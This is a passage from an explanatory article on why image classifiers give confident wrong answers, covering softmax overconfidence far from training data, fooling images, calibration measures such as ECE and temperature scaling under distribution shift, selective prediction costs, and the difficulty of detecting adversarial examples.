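$$z_{\text{panda}} = 0.5\alpha + 4, \qquad z_{\text{gibbon}} = 0.8\alpha + 1$$

At α = 1, the logit for "panda" is 2.7 higher than the logit for "gibbon", and softmax gives "panda" a probability of 94%. The two are equal at α = 10. The probability of "gibbon" reaches 95% at α = 20 and 99.9994% at α = 50. For large enough α, the initial lead of "panda" makes no difference because only the slopes matter. Dividing the logits by a constant, as temperature scaling does, would only delay this high confidence until a larger α.

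Hein and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1 and so can't go to infinity. They tested the idea anyway, on networks for four image collections. They multiplied the values in pictures of random static until the confidence reached 99.9%, which typically took a factor of 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then clipped the values back to between 0 and 1. On every network, at least 98.7% of the clipped pictures still had a confidence above 95%. With a factor of 8.1, clipping leaves about seven-eighths of the values at full brightness, so the CIFAR-10 pictures were nearly white with scattered darker specks.

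The theorem doesn't explain adversarial examples by itself. It concerns inputs very far from the data, while the altered panda was within one brightness level of a real photograph. Hein and colleagues call adversarial examples a related but different problem. In both cases, the lead grows with the distance travelled times the slope. The theorem covers almost any direction, so the distance has to be very long, while an attacker gets the same lead over a tiny distance by choosing an exceptionally steep direction.

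The theorem describes what happens when one input is scaled up without limit. Strange photographs are not scaled-up versions of other images, so the theorem is consistent with evidence that confidence doesn't always rise as pictures become stranger. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often drift towards a constant, cautious answer as inputs move away from the training data. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) finds that high confidence far from the training data is a clear problem in low dimensions but occurs less reliably in deep networks on common image tests.

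### Confident labels for meaningless pictures

Goodfellow and colleagues tested several classifiers on random noise, drawing every value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They counted an error whenever a classifier assigned any class a probability above 50%.

| Classifier | Trained on | Static given a class above 50% | Average confidence on those |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
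| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with separate outputs | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax classifier with no hidden layers | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network with softmax | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The second network scores each class separately, so its outputs don't have to sum to one and can all be close to zero. That made it less prone to errors, but it still gave a confident label to most of the static. The need to choose from a fixed list is therefore only part of the problem.

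This test was harsh for the digit networks because about two-thirds of the values in the static were outside the range from 0 to 1, so the inputs were not valid images. Hein and colleagues used blurred noise within the valid range, and their MNIST network had an average confidence of only 46% on it, compared with 99% on real digits. Their CIFAR-10 network still averaged 83% on the noise. A network's confidence on noise depends a lot on both the noise and the network.

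Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to search for meaningless pictures that a network would classify with high confidence. The algorithm repeatedly made random changes to pictures and kept the highest-scoring one for each class. When they ran it on a network trained to recognize the ten digits, it took fewer than 50 rounds to find, for each digit, static that the network labelled as that digit with 99.99% confidence.

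ImageNet was harder. After 20,000 rounds of changing individual pixels, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.6%, although 45 classes had a picture with at least 99%. The algorithm did much better when it evolved small programs that draw regular patterns, reaching a median of 88.1% after 5,000 rounds. Many of the patterns contained something typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". A classifier only has to learn what distinguishes a baseball from the other 999 classes, so a picture of the stitching alone can score highly.

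The search did worst on cats and dogs. One possible reason, according to Nguyen and colleagues, is that ImageNet has many breeds, and a picture with some features of one breed also raises the logits of similar breeds. Softmax gives a breed a high value only when its logit is well above all the others.

One remedy is to add a class for meaningless pictures. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the ImageNet network with 9,000 of the patterns in a class of their own, and the median confidence reached by a new search fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The remedy failed for digits, where the search still found new pictures with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a maxout network to make no errors on static, but a single gradient step starting from static could still fool it.

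### Networks that lose confidence with distance

The logits of a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point, are

$$z_k(x) = \sum_l c_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|_2^2}$$

where the $x_l$ are the stored points, the $c_{kl}$ are weights and γ sets how quickly the response fades. Far from all the stored points, every logit is close to zero, so the leads vanish and each class gets an equal share. Hein and colleagues proved this with an explicit bound. If the lead can't exceed 10 at a stored point and γ is 1, then at a distance of 2 from the nearest stored point it can't exceed 0.18. With two classes, that is a confidence of at most 55%.

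An attack can still make an RBF network wrong. When Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method on one, it misclassified 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence in the wrong labels was 1.2%. The highest of ten softmax values is always at least 10%, so this network, too, must have scored its classes separately, which explains part of the difference in confidence between it and softmax networks.

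The drawback is that RBF networks generalise poorly. A unit that responds only near one stored picture doesn't recognise the same object after a significant shift or distortion. The RBF network's average confidence on ordinary test digits was only 60.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to train deeper networks of this kind, but those that resisted attack had high error rates even on their training pictures.

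Hein and colleagues tried to get a similar effect from ordinary networks by training them differently. One version trained the network to give all classes equal probabilities on noise pictures. Another did the same for the picture near each noise picture that got the highest confidence, which it found with projected gradient descent, as in adversarial training. The table gives average confidence for CIFAR-10 networks. In the third column, an attacker altered the noise to raise the confidence, and in the fourth, the attacker altered real test pictures.

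| Training | Noise | Altered noise | Adversarial examples | Error rate on ordinary test pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 82.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 8.87% |
| With noise | 10.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% | 8.87% |
| With worst-case noise | 10.0% | 11.2% | 63.3% | 8.44% |

Training on noise alone fixed the problem for noise but for almost nothing else. The worst-case version was much more effective and did not reduce accuracy. It even lowered confidence on adversarial examples, though none were used in training. But it made no difference on CIFAR-100 photographs, where all three networks' confidence averaged about 76%. The theorem also still applied. The typical factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence on static rose from 8.1 to 45.3 but remained finite.

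### How an attacker sets the confidence

Projected gradient descent searches for the highest loss within the perturbation budget. The loss keeps rising after the label has changed, so the attack continues past the decision boundary. It uses the rest of the budget to lower the correct class's probability further, which usually also increases a wrong class's lead. The result can be a confident error even if the attacker only wanted a misclassification.

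In the toy panda example, high confidence in the wrong label takes only a slightly larger change to the image than flipping the label does. The label changes at an ε of 0.0033, and confidence reaches 90% at 0.0048, 99% at 0.0064 and 99.9% at 0.0079. Each further nine takes another 0.0015, so an attacker can get 99.99% with less than three times the change that barely flips the label. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit further in the direction of the attack, a real maxout network's logits followed nearly straight lines with a few bends, and its predictions became extreme.

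An attacker can also choose the confidence level, as κ allows in Carlini and Wagner's attack. Nguyen and colleagues used gradients to make meaningless pictures and kept going until the confidence reached 99.99%. An attacker who wanted to avoid suspicion could stop at 80%, or at whatever confidence is normal for real photographs.

A high score is therefore not evidence that a picture is free of tampering. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues, average confidence was 94.9% for real test pictures and 100.0% for adversarial examples with changes of up to about 25 brightness levels. In a randomly chosen pair of one real and one adversarial picture, the real one has the higher confidence only about 3% of the time, so a rule that rejected low-confidence pictures would mostly reject real ones.

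An attacker's control over confidence depends on how much they can change the image and on their access to the network. The stop-sign stickers, which had to work from many angles, often gave LISA-CNN only moderate confidence in the wrong speed limit. High confidence transfers between networks less well than labels do. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterns for one ImageNet network and showed them to another with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The second network gave 64% of the patterns the same label as the first, but both networks gave that label with at least 99% confidence for only 6% of them.

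## Does confidence fall when the images change?

When fog, a new camera or an unfamiliar breed of dog makes a classifier less accurate, its confidence usually falls too, but by less than its accuracy. This gap tends to be largest when the pictures look normal. Nobody is choosing the pictures to exploit the network's weak points, so what matters is the average over many pictures. A network that is right 60% of the time in fog is less useful than it was in sunshine, but it misleads people only if it reports more confidence than that, such as 85%.

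### Measuring the gap

As a formula, perfect calibration means that at every confidence level $p$,

$$P(\text{label is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

No test set contains enough pictures with a confidence of exactly 83.7% to check this directly. Researchers therefore sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. To get the expected calibration error (ECE), they average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of pictures:

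$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of pictures in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a classifier labels 100 clear pictures and 100 foggy ones, and its predictions fall into two bins.

| Pictures | Average confidence in bin | Number in bin | Number correct | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 95% | 60 | 54 | 90% | 5 points |
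| Clear | 70% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 5 points |
| Foggy | 95% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 25 points |
| Foggy | 70% | 60 | 30 | 50% | 20 points |

On the clear pictures the ECE is 5%, even though the classifier's average confidence is 85% and its accuracy is 84%. It is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other. These gaps mostly cancel in the overall averages, but not in the ECE, which uses their absolute values. On the foggy pictures the ECE is 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 20, or 22%. With the fog, 20 pictures moved to the lower bin, which brought average confidence down to 80%, but accuracy fell to 58%.

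ECE depends on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of pictures, so values from different papers are only roughly comparable. A low ECE also doesn't mean that a classifier is accurate. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated if it ignores the picture and just reports how common each class is. With ten equally common classes, it would always be 10% confident and right 10% of the time.

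Many papers therefore also report the Brier score, which is $\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$ averaged over the pictures. Here $p_k$ is the probability the classifier gives class $k$, and $q_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A perfect classifier scores 0, and the one that always gives every class 10% scores 0.9.

### Dividing the logits by one number

The standard repair for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended in 2017. It divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

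$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. The cat picture with logits of 4, 2 and 1 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" had a confidence of 84%. With $T = 2$ the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence drops to 63%. Because $T$ is positive, dividing by it doesn't change the order of the classes or the classifier's accuracy.

One chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled images the network didn't see in training. The network's parameters stay fixed, and the calculation takes a fraction of a second. This correction cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, and from 5.5% to 1.9% for the 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet. More flexible corrections did no better, because the networks' logits were mostly too large by a common factor. On CIFAR-100, vector scaling, which gives each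 class its own multiplier, produced nearly the same result, and fitting a full matrix of weights to the logits overfitted so badly that the ECE rose to 25.5%.

Temperature scaling relies on future pictures resembling the held-out ones used to choose the temperature $T$. Suppose a two-class network is right 88% of the time when one logit leads the other by 4. Softmax turns that lead into 98% confidence, but dividing the logits by $T = 2$ reduces the lead to 2 and the confidence to 88%, which matches the accuracy. If pictures taken in fog with the same original lead of 4 are right only 70% of the time, matching that accuracy would take a temperature of about 4.7. But $T$ stays at 2, and the confidence at 88%, because the held-out pictures gave no information about fog.

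Temperature scaling also normally treats every picture as having one right label, even if people disagree about it. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured how much this matters on CIFAR-10 test pictures, each labelled by about 51 people. For three sizes of ResNet, the temperature that best matched the spread of human answers was 1.26 to 1.32 times the one fitted to single labels. But using it improved the Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.003, compared with an average of 0.079 for language tasks on which people disagree much more. So this is a minor problem for everyday objects. It could be a bigger one for medical scans on which doctors often disagree, but Dogah's vision experiments covered only CIFAR-10.

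### Blurred and noisy pictures

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of calibration methods under distribution shift. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then tested them on corrupted pictures. The corruptions came from a 2019 benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, which adds blur, noise, weather effects and digital distortions to ordinary test pictures. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types of corruption at five intensities each, making 80 corrupted versions of each test set.

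Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the corruption grew. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary pictures and mild corruptions, but its ECE rose sharply under stronger ones, though it was still considerably better than no correction on these two image collections. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, nearly every alternative had a better Brier score than temperature scaling, and in a test on advertising clicks, temperature scaling did worse than no correction.

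The best method overall was an ensemble, which averages the softmax values of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree on familiar pictures, so the average stays high. On unfamiliar pictures, each may be confident in a different answer, which lowers the average. For example, if three of five networks give "panda" 90% and "gibbon" 10%, and the other two give the reverse, the average for "panda" is 58%.

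Ovadia and colleagues used ensembles of ten networks, but five gave most of the benefit. They also tested whether the ensemble did better just because it had more parameters. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't improve its accuracy or calibration under moderate or strong corruption, so the benefit seems to come from disagreement between the networks. The drawback is that every picture has to go through all of them.

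An ensemble's calibration still deteriorated as the corruption grew, but more slowly. Ensembles also offer little protection against an attacker, as the 2014 attack on twelve maxout networks showed.

### Photographs that nobody altered

A network can also be confidently wrong about ordinary photographs of things it has learned to recognise. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ImageNet-A, a test set of such photographs. The title is a little misleading, since the researchers selected the pictures rather than changing any pixels.

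According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), the researchers started with photographs that people had uploaded and tagged, and ran an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on them. They discarded every photograph whose predicted label matched the tag or was wrong with low confidence. Then they removed by hand pictures containing several objects. That left 7,500 photographs from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

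The selection therefore guaranteed a confident error from that ResNet-50 on every picture in the set. The set also can't be used to estimate how common such errors are, because the researchers discarded all the photographs that the network classified well. Classifiers of other designs also did badly on these pictures, which is more informative because they played no part in the selection. Different networks seem to share some weaknesses on natural images, much as they share adversarial examples. A companion set, ImageNet-O, contains things that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

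### New kinds of familiar things

ImageNet-A shows that confident errors on normal-looking photographs exist, but measuring how confidence responds to a shift needs a fairer sample. For *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) created one by training networks on broad categories with some subtypes left out of each. For example, a network might be trained on aeroplanes and cars as "vehicle" and birds and cats as "animal", then tested on whether it classifies a ship as a vehicle and a deer as an animal. The test pictures are clear, and the correct category is still one of the network's options.

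Their largest test used 25 ImageNet categories, with 383 subtypes in training and 3,872 new ones held out. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 are smaller tests, with two familiar and two new subtypes per category. A fourth test grouped species from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, into 25 biological orders. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50, with familiar subtypes first and new ones second.

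| Test | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 2.5% → 21.7% |
| Living-17 | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 4.5% → 27.6% |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 4.4% → 26.5% |
| iNaturalist, 25 orders | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 10.3% → 19.3% |

On Nonliving-26, the network got more than half of the new subtypes wrong while reporting an average confidence of 72%.

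Some of this would happen under any shift, so Su and colleagues compared it with the effect of visible damage, applying 15 kinds of corruption to the familiar pictures at five severities. For each kind, they estimated the severity at which the ResNet-50 would lose as much accuracy as it had on the new subtypes, and recorded how much confidence it lost at that severity. They left out corruptions that were always too harsh or too mild to match that loss of accuracy.

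When corruption and new subtypes reduced accuracy equally, by about 28 points on average, corruption lowered confidence by an average of 17.3 points and new subtypes by only 9.9. Confidence therefore fell about three-fifths as much as accuracy when the images were visibly damaged, but only about a third as much when they looked normal. Corruption lowered confidence more in all four tests. The difference is least certain for iNaturalist, where the researchers could match only 3 of the 15 corruptions, and they ran this comparison on only one network design.

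A likely reason is that the network never had to learn what distinguishes one kind of vehicle from another. If training rewards it for treating aeroplanes and cars alike, its internal values for a ship may end up resembling those for an aeroplane or a car. The researchers scored each picture by how far the network's internal values for it were from the nearest familiar class. By this score, the new subtypes looked slightly less novel than the familiar ones, which supports this explanation.

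More varied training pictures reduced overconfidence on new subtypes. The ImageNet category for dogs included 117 familiar subtypes, and the network stayed well calibrated on new subtypes of dog. Across the 25 categories, overconfidence fell as the number of familiar subtypes rose (rank correlation of −0.82). In a controlled test, the researchers kept the number of training pictures per category fixed but spread them over four subtypes instead of one. ECE then rose by 23 points between familiar and new subtypes, compared with 31 points when training used one subtype.

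Temperature scaling fitted on familiar subtypes lowered the ResNet-50's ECE on new ImageNet subtypes from 21.7% to 17.8%, and on new iNaturalist species from 19.3% to 8.3%. In both cases the ECE on familiar subtypes fell to 1.4%, so anyone who checked only familiar pictures would think the correction had worked almost perfectly. A temperature fitted to the new subtypes closed most of the gap, but choosing it requires knowing which pictures are new. A low-confidence threshold that flagged 5% of familiar pictures caught only 6% of new ones on iNaturalist and 12% to 16% in the other three tests.

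### Satellite pictures under cloud

Visible damage doesn't always lower confidence by much either. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers, on four collections of satellite and aerial images. Eight had been trained on pictures of the Earth and seven on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. The researchers kept each encoder fixed and trained only a final linear layer to classify the images, as users of these models commonly do. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels of severity.

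Accuracy averaged 84% on clean images, 34% under cloud of severity 3 and 15% at severity 5, the highest level. Cloud covered the whole scene at that level, so even an ideal classifier might have got many images wrong. Its confidence would have been low, however, whereas nearly all the classifiers tested were overconfident.

Lehmann and colleagues tried three remedies:

| Remedy | Effect under cloud | Drawback |
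| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images | ECE at severity 3 went from 40.0% to 40.3% for the Earth-trained encoders and from 24.1% to 25.1% for the photograph-trained ones | Useless under this shift |
| Ensemble of five linear layers | Partial improvement at severity 3 | Uneven; for one encoder, ECE fell by 2.6 points at severity 3 but rose by 2.7 at severity 5 |
| Gaussian-process output layer | ECE roughly halved under severe cloud, with similar accuracy | ECE on clean images rose from about 3.6% to 10.8% |

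A Gaussian process uses a range of functions that fit the training data instead of a single set of weights, and its predictions can become less certain where those functions disagree. It helped most under heavy cloud, but it would be a worse choice for someone who works mainly with clear images. It was also harder to train, and the first version gave unstable results.

The ensembles were probably weaker here than in the 2019 study because of how the researchers built them. Ovadia and colleagues trained ten complete networks, which could each process a blurred picture differently. The five linear layers here all received the same internal values from one encoder. If the cloud distorted those values in a misleading way, all five layers were likely to make errors together.

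The Earth-trained encoders were no more accurate than the others under corruption, and as a group they had a higher ECE in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity. Their internal values also changed less when the images got worse. On a similarity scale where 1 means the overall arrangement of the images is unchanged, they averaged about 0.82 and the photograph-trained encoders about 0.61. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the change that would lower the model's confidence may therefore never reach the final layer. This explanation is tentative because the two groups also differed in size and design, and because one Earth-trained encoder, Panopticon, was the least overconfident of all by the researchers' count of confident errors, even though its internal values changed little.

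### Are newer networks better?

Tests reported by 2021 gave reason to hope that the problem was shrinking. Minderer and colleagues tested their 180 networks, from 16 families, on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on several shifted versions, including corrupted photographs, drawings and sculptures of the same classes, and ImageNet-A. As corruption grew, calibration worsened more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses convolutions, than for the other families, both before and after temperature scaling. For some recent families, calibration worsened so slowly that the researchers considered the loss of accuracy the more important practical problem.

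Within most model families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary images but better calibrated on shifted images.

The results from 2026 are less encouraging. Su and colleagues tested five designs on new subtypes, and a vision transformer had the highest ECE in each of the four larger tests. Its ECE on the 25 ImageNet categories was 33.8%, compared with 21.7% for the ResNet-50 and 21.4% for AlexNet, a design from 2012. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, was also worse than the ResNet-50, at 25.4%.

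These findings don't directly contradict those from 2021. Su and colleagues trained every network from scratch, and their transformer was less accurate than the ResNet-50 even on familiar subtypes. The transformers that Minderer and colleagues tested were pretrained on very large labelled image collections. A transformer's good calibration seems to depend on more than its design, although Minderer and colleagues found that more pretraining images made no consistent difference for one convolutional family.

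Pretraining did help in the subtype tests. When Su and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 detailed classes, ECE rose by 12.8 points on new subtypes instead of 19.2. Accuracy fell about as much as it did without pretraining, but confidence fell further, by 14.5 points instead of 11.2. Presumably, the network had learned finer distinctions that helped it tell new subtypes from familiar ones.

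The findings also conflict on whether good calibration on ordinary pictures predicts good calibration on shifted ones. Minderer and colleagues found that the network designs best calibrated on ordinary ImageNet pictures were also the best calibrated on a range of shifted ones. Ovadia and colleagues had found no such link among methods for improving calibration. Among the satellite encoders, the ranking by ECE on clean images was almost unrelated to the ranking under cloud of severity 3 (rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). This may be partly because the encoders differed little on clean images, where the Earth-trained and photograph-trained groups had average ECEs of 3.4% and 3.8%.

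No single satellite encoder was best under every shift either. Swin-Tiny, a small transformer trained on ordinary photographs, had an ECE of 9% under cloud of severity 3, the lowest of the 16, but was in the middle of the group under motion blur. Large pretrained transformers look like a reasonable starting point for photographs that may be blurred or noisy. For other kinds of shift, the only good way to choose a network is to test the candidates on that shift.

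### Calibrating for a known shift

A change in the images doesn't have to ruin calibration. Night photographs may be harder on average, but if a network gives the harder ones suitably lower confidence, the pictures it labels with 80% confidence can still be right 80% of the time. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, turned this into an exact condition. Let $r(x)$ be the true chance that the network's label for picture $x$ is correct. Calibration is as good on the new pictures as on the old ones if, at every confidence level $p$,

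$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[r(x) \mid \text{confidence} = p\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[r(x) \mid \text{confidence} = p\big]$$

The two sets of pictures can therefore look completely different, as long as these averages match.

The method trains the network to satisfy the condition. It needs labelled pictures from the old setting but only unlabelled pictures from the new one. An extra output estimates the true class probabilities, and the training loss includes a penalty when the average estimate at the same confidence level differs between old and new pictures.

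In the hardest test, networks learned digits from two collections of handwriting and then classified photographs of house numbers. The last column of the table shows the results networks could achieve with labels for the house numbers.

| Network | ECE without correction | Temperature scaling | New method | With labelled house numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5 | 61.9% | 61.3% | 21.5% | 1.0% |
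| ResNet20 | 68.2% | 68.1% | 36.8% | 0.5% |
| DenseNet40 | 80.8% | 77.2% | 38.4% | 0.9% |

This is a large improvement over temperature scaling, but an ECE of 21% to 38% is still poor. An earlier method designed for shift was almost as good for LeNet-5, at 23.7%. The new method did better on easier changes. When LeNet-5 classified handwritten digits from two collections it hadn't trained on, the method reduced the ECE from 27.3% to 8.5% for one and from 22.9% to 8.1% for the other.

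The method relies on the extra output's estimates, which come from labelled pictures of the old setting and may be wrong in the new one. It also assumes that a given picture has the same label probabilities in both settings. Someone has to collect pictures from the new setting before the network can adapt, which is feasible when a company moves its cameras to a new site but not when the change is a surprise.

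Other methods try to reduce overconfidence during the original training, without knowing how the images will later change. Xie and colleagues penalized networks for departing from what they had learned early in training, then tested them on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their ResNet-50 had a lower ECE than most competing methods at every level of corruption, though its ECE still varied with the severity of the corruption.

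## Why is a confident wrong answer a safety problem?

A wrong label does the most harm when a system acts on it without checking. To try to prevent this, many systems act on their own only when the classifier's confidence is high, and otherwise send the image to a person or a slower program. Catching a mistake made with 60% confidence then takes only a little extra time, but the system still acts on a mistake made with 99% confidence without checking it.

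### When should a system act on its own?

Let $r$ be the chance that a label is wrong, $L$ the cost of acting on a wrong label and $H$ the cost of handing the picture over. If acting on a correct label costs nothing, acting costs $rL$ on average, so the system should act when

$$rL < H, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r < \frac{H}{L}$$

If a wrong action costs $1,000 and a check costs $10, the system should act without checking when the chance of error is below 1%. For a calibrated classifier, that means a confidence above 99%.

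Suppose a system loses 1,000 when it acts on a wrong label and 10 when it sends an image for checking, and it chooses the option with the lower expected loss. GoogLeNet labeled the original panda photograph correctly with 57.7% confidence. If that confidence is taken as the probability that the label is right, acting on it has an expected loss of 423, so the system sends the photograph for checking. GoogLeNet labeled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, which puts the expected loss at only 7, so the system acts on the wrong label without checking it and loses 1,000.

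Under this rule, a classifier that has low confidence in its mistakes can cost less than a more accurate one that is confident when wrong. Suppose one classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 pictures, always with confidence above 99%. Its mistakes cost 50,000. Another mislabels 100, always with lower confidence, and also has low confidence in 200 correct labels. It hands over those 300 pictures, which costs 3,000.

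The formula assumes that the person checking is always right. If that person errs with probability $h$, the expected loss from a handover is $H + hL$, and the limit on $r$ rises to $H/L + h$. With a 2% human error rate, the confidence threshold in the example falls from 99% to 97%. The harm also depends on the kind of mistake. Missing a tumour is usually worse than a false alarm, so a medical system may need a higher threshold for "healthy" than for "tumour". In a moving car there may be no time to ask anyone, so the cautious alternative is to slow down.

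Researchers call this arrangement selective prediction, or classification with a reject option. C. K. Chow studied it for character recognition in 1957. The two basic measures are coverage, the share of pictures the system accepts, and selective risk, the error rate among those it accepts.

### Does low confidence pick out the mistakes?

On familiar pictures, a classifier's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. But the wrong answers still had an average confidence of 80% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100. So it is safer for a designer to choose the confidence cut-off for accepting answers by counting mistakes on labelled pictures than to assume that answers given with 99% confidence are right 99% of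 the time.

A more elaborate warning signal is not necessarily better. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 that labelled 92.92% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, then compared several ways of ranking its answers. Ordinary confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 92.3% of the time. Entropy, which measures how evenly the softmax values are spread over the classes, did as well. Feature distance, which measures how far the network's internal values for a picture are from the average for its predicted class, did so 82.2% of the time. Combining all three signals gave 88.1%, which was worse than using confidence alone.

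The next table applies the costs of 1,000 and 10 to Gogulapati's counts. The system accepts the most trusted share of the pictures and hands over the rest.

| Share accepted | Mistakes accepted, using confidence | Total cost | Mistakes accepted, using feature distance | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 50% | 8 | 58,000 | 48 | 98,000 |
| 70% | 43 | 73,000 | 157 | 187,000 |
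| 80% | 98 | 118,000 | 269 | 289,000 |
| 90% | 283 | 293,000 | 461 | 471,000 |
| 100% | 708 | 708,000 | 708 | 708,000 |

The cheapest of these options is to automatically accept the half of the pictures with the highest confidence, which costs 42% less than having a person check everything. Accepting another 2,000 pictures loses money because it adds 35 mistakes, an error rate of 1.75% among those pictures. Using feature distance instead saves almost nothing at any of these cut-offs. The comparison comes from one training run on one collection, and Gogulapati notes that more sophisticated distance measures might do better.

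Confidence also helps somewhat in detecting pictures that belong to none of the classes. When Hendrycks and Gimpel showed their CIFAR-10 network photographs of scenes such as rooms and landscapes, it gave a CIFAR-10 picture higher confidence than a scene 95% of the time, but its confidence on the scenes still averaged 72%. A CIFAR-100 network averaged 56% confidence on scenes and 77% on random noise, even though noise is less like its training pictures.

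This kind of screening is least reliable when the new inputs resemble the old ones, as with the new subtypes in the previous section. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found an even more serious failure in *TrustAgent-RFF*, where they used neural networks to identify radio transmitters from tiny distortions in their signals, then changed conditions such as the receiver, the distance or the day. On three collections of signals, 45.4%, 51.9% and 83.9% of the answers with at least 90% confidence were wrong. At an error rate of 83.9%, each automatic action in the example above would cost 839 on average, compared with 10 for a check.

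Liu and colleagues used other evidence before accepting an answer, including whether it stayed the same after small changes to the signal and whether the network's internal values resembled those for known signals from the same device. No single check was best on every collection. A stable answer can still be wrong, because the signal may lie well inside a region that the network consistently misclassifies.

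### Can a separate detector catch an attack?

Because attackers can often raise the confidence in a wrong label, researchers built detectors that use signs other than confidence to recognise adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors. Some used a second neural network, some checked for unusual statistics in the image or in the network's internal values, and some relied on blurring or randomness.

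Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had believed, even when the attacker didn't know that the detector existed. All ten failed against an attacker who knew exactly how they worked. Five made the network no more robust, three made it only slightly more robust, and two helped only on simple images.

Grosse and colleagues built a detector by retraining a digit network with an eleventh class reserved for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of attacks made against the original network, but the extra class is one more label for an attacker to avoid. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average Euclidean length of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

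Where the detector was a separate network, they combined its output with the classifier's logits into a function with one extra logit, which was the largest whenever the detector raised an alarm. They then ran their existing attack on that function. On digits, the attack again succeeded every time, with an average perturbation length of 2.31. On CIFAR-10, these two detectors were too weak to use even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them, because catching 70% of adversarial examples meant flagging 40% of ordinary pictures.

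Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection is only slightly easier than classification, even though a detector doesn't have to work out the right label. Suppose a classifier can refuse to answer. It is robust on a picture $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every picture within a distance ε of $x$, either refuses or gives the correct label. Given such a classifier, one can build another that has no option to refuse and is robust within ε/2.

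The construction works as follows. Suppose an attacker moves $x$ to $\hat{x}$, at most ε/2 away. If the original system labels $\hat{x}$, keep that label. If it refuses, search all pictures within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that picture. The search must succeed, because $x$ itself is close enough and the system accepts it. Any picture $x'$ that the search finds satisfies

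$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

The original system never gives a wrong label within ε of $x$, so the label of $x'$ must be right. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

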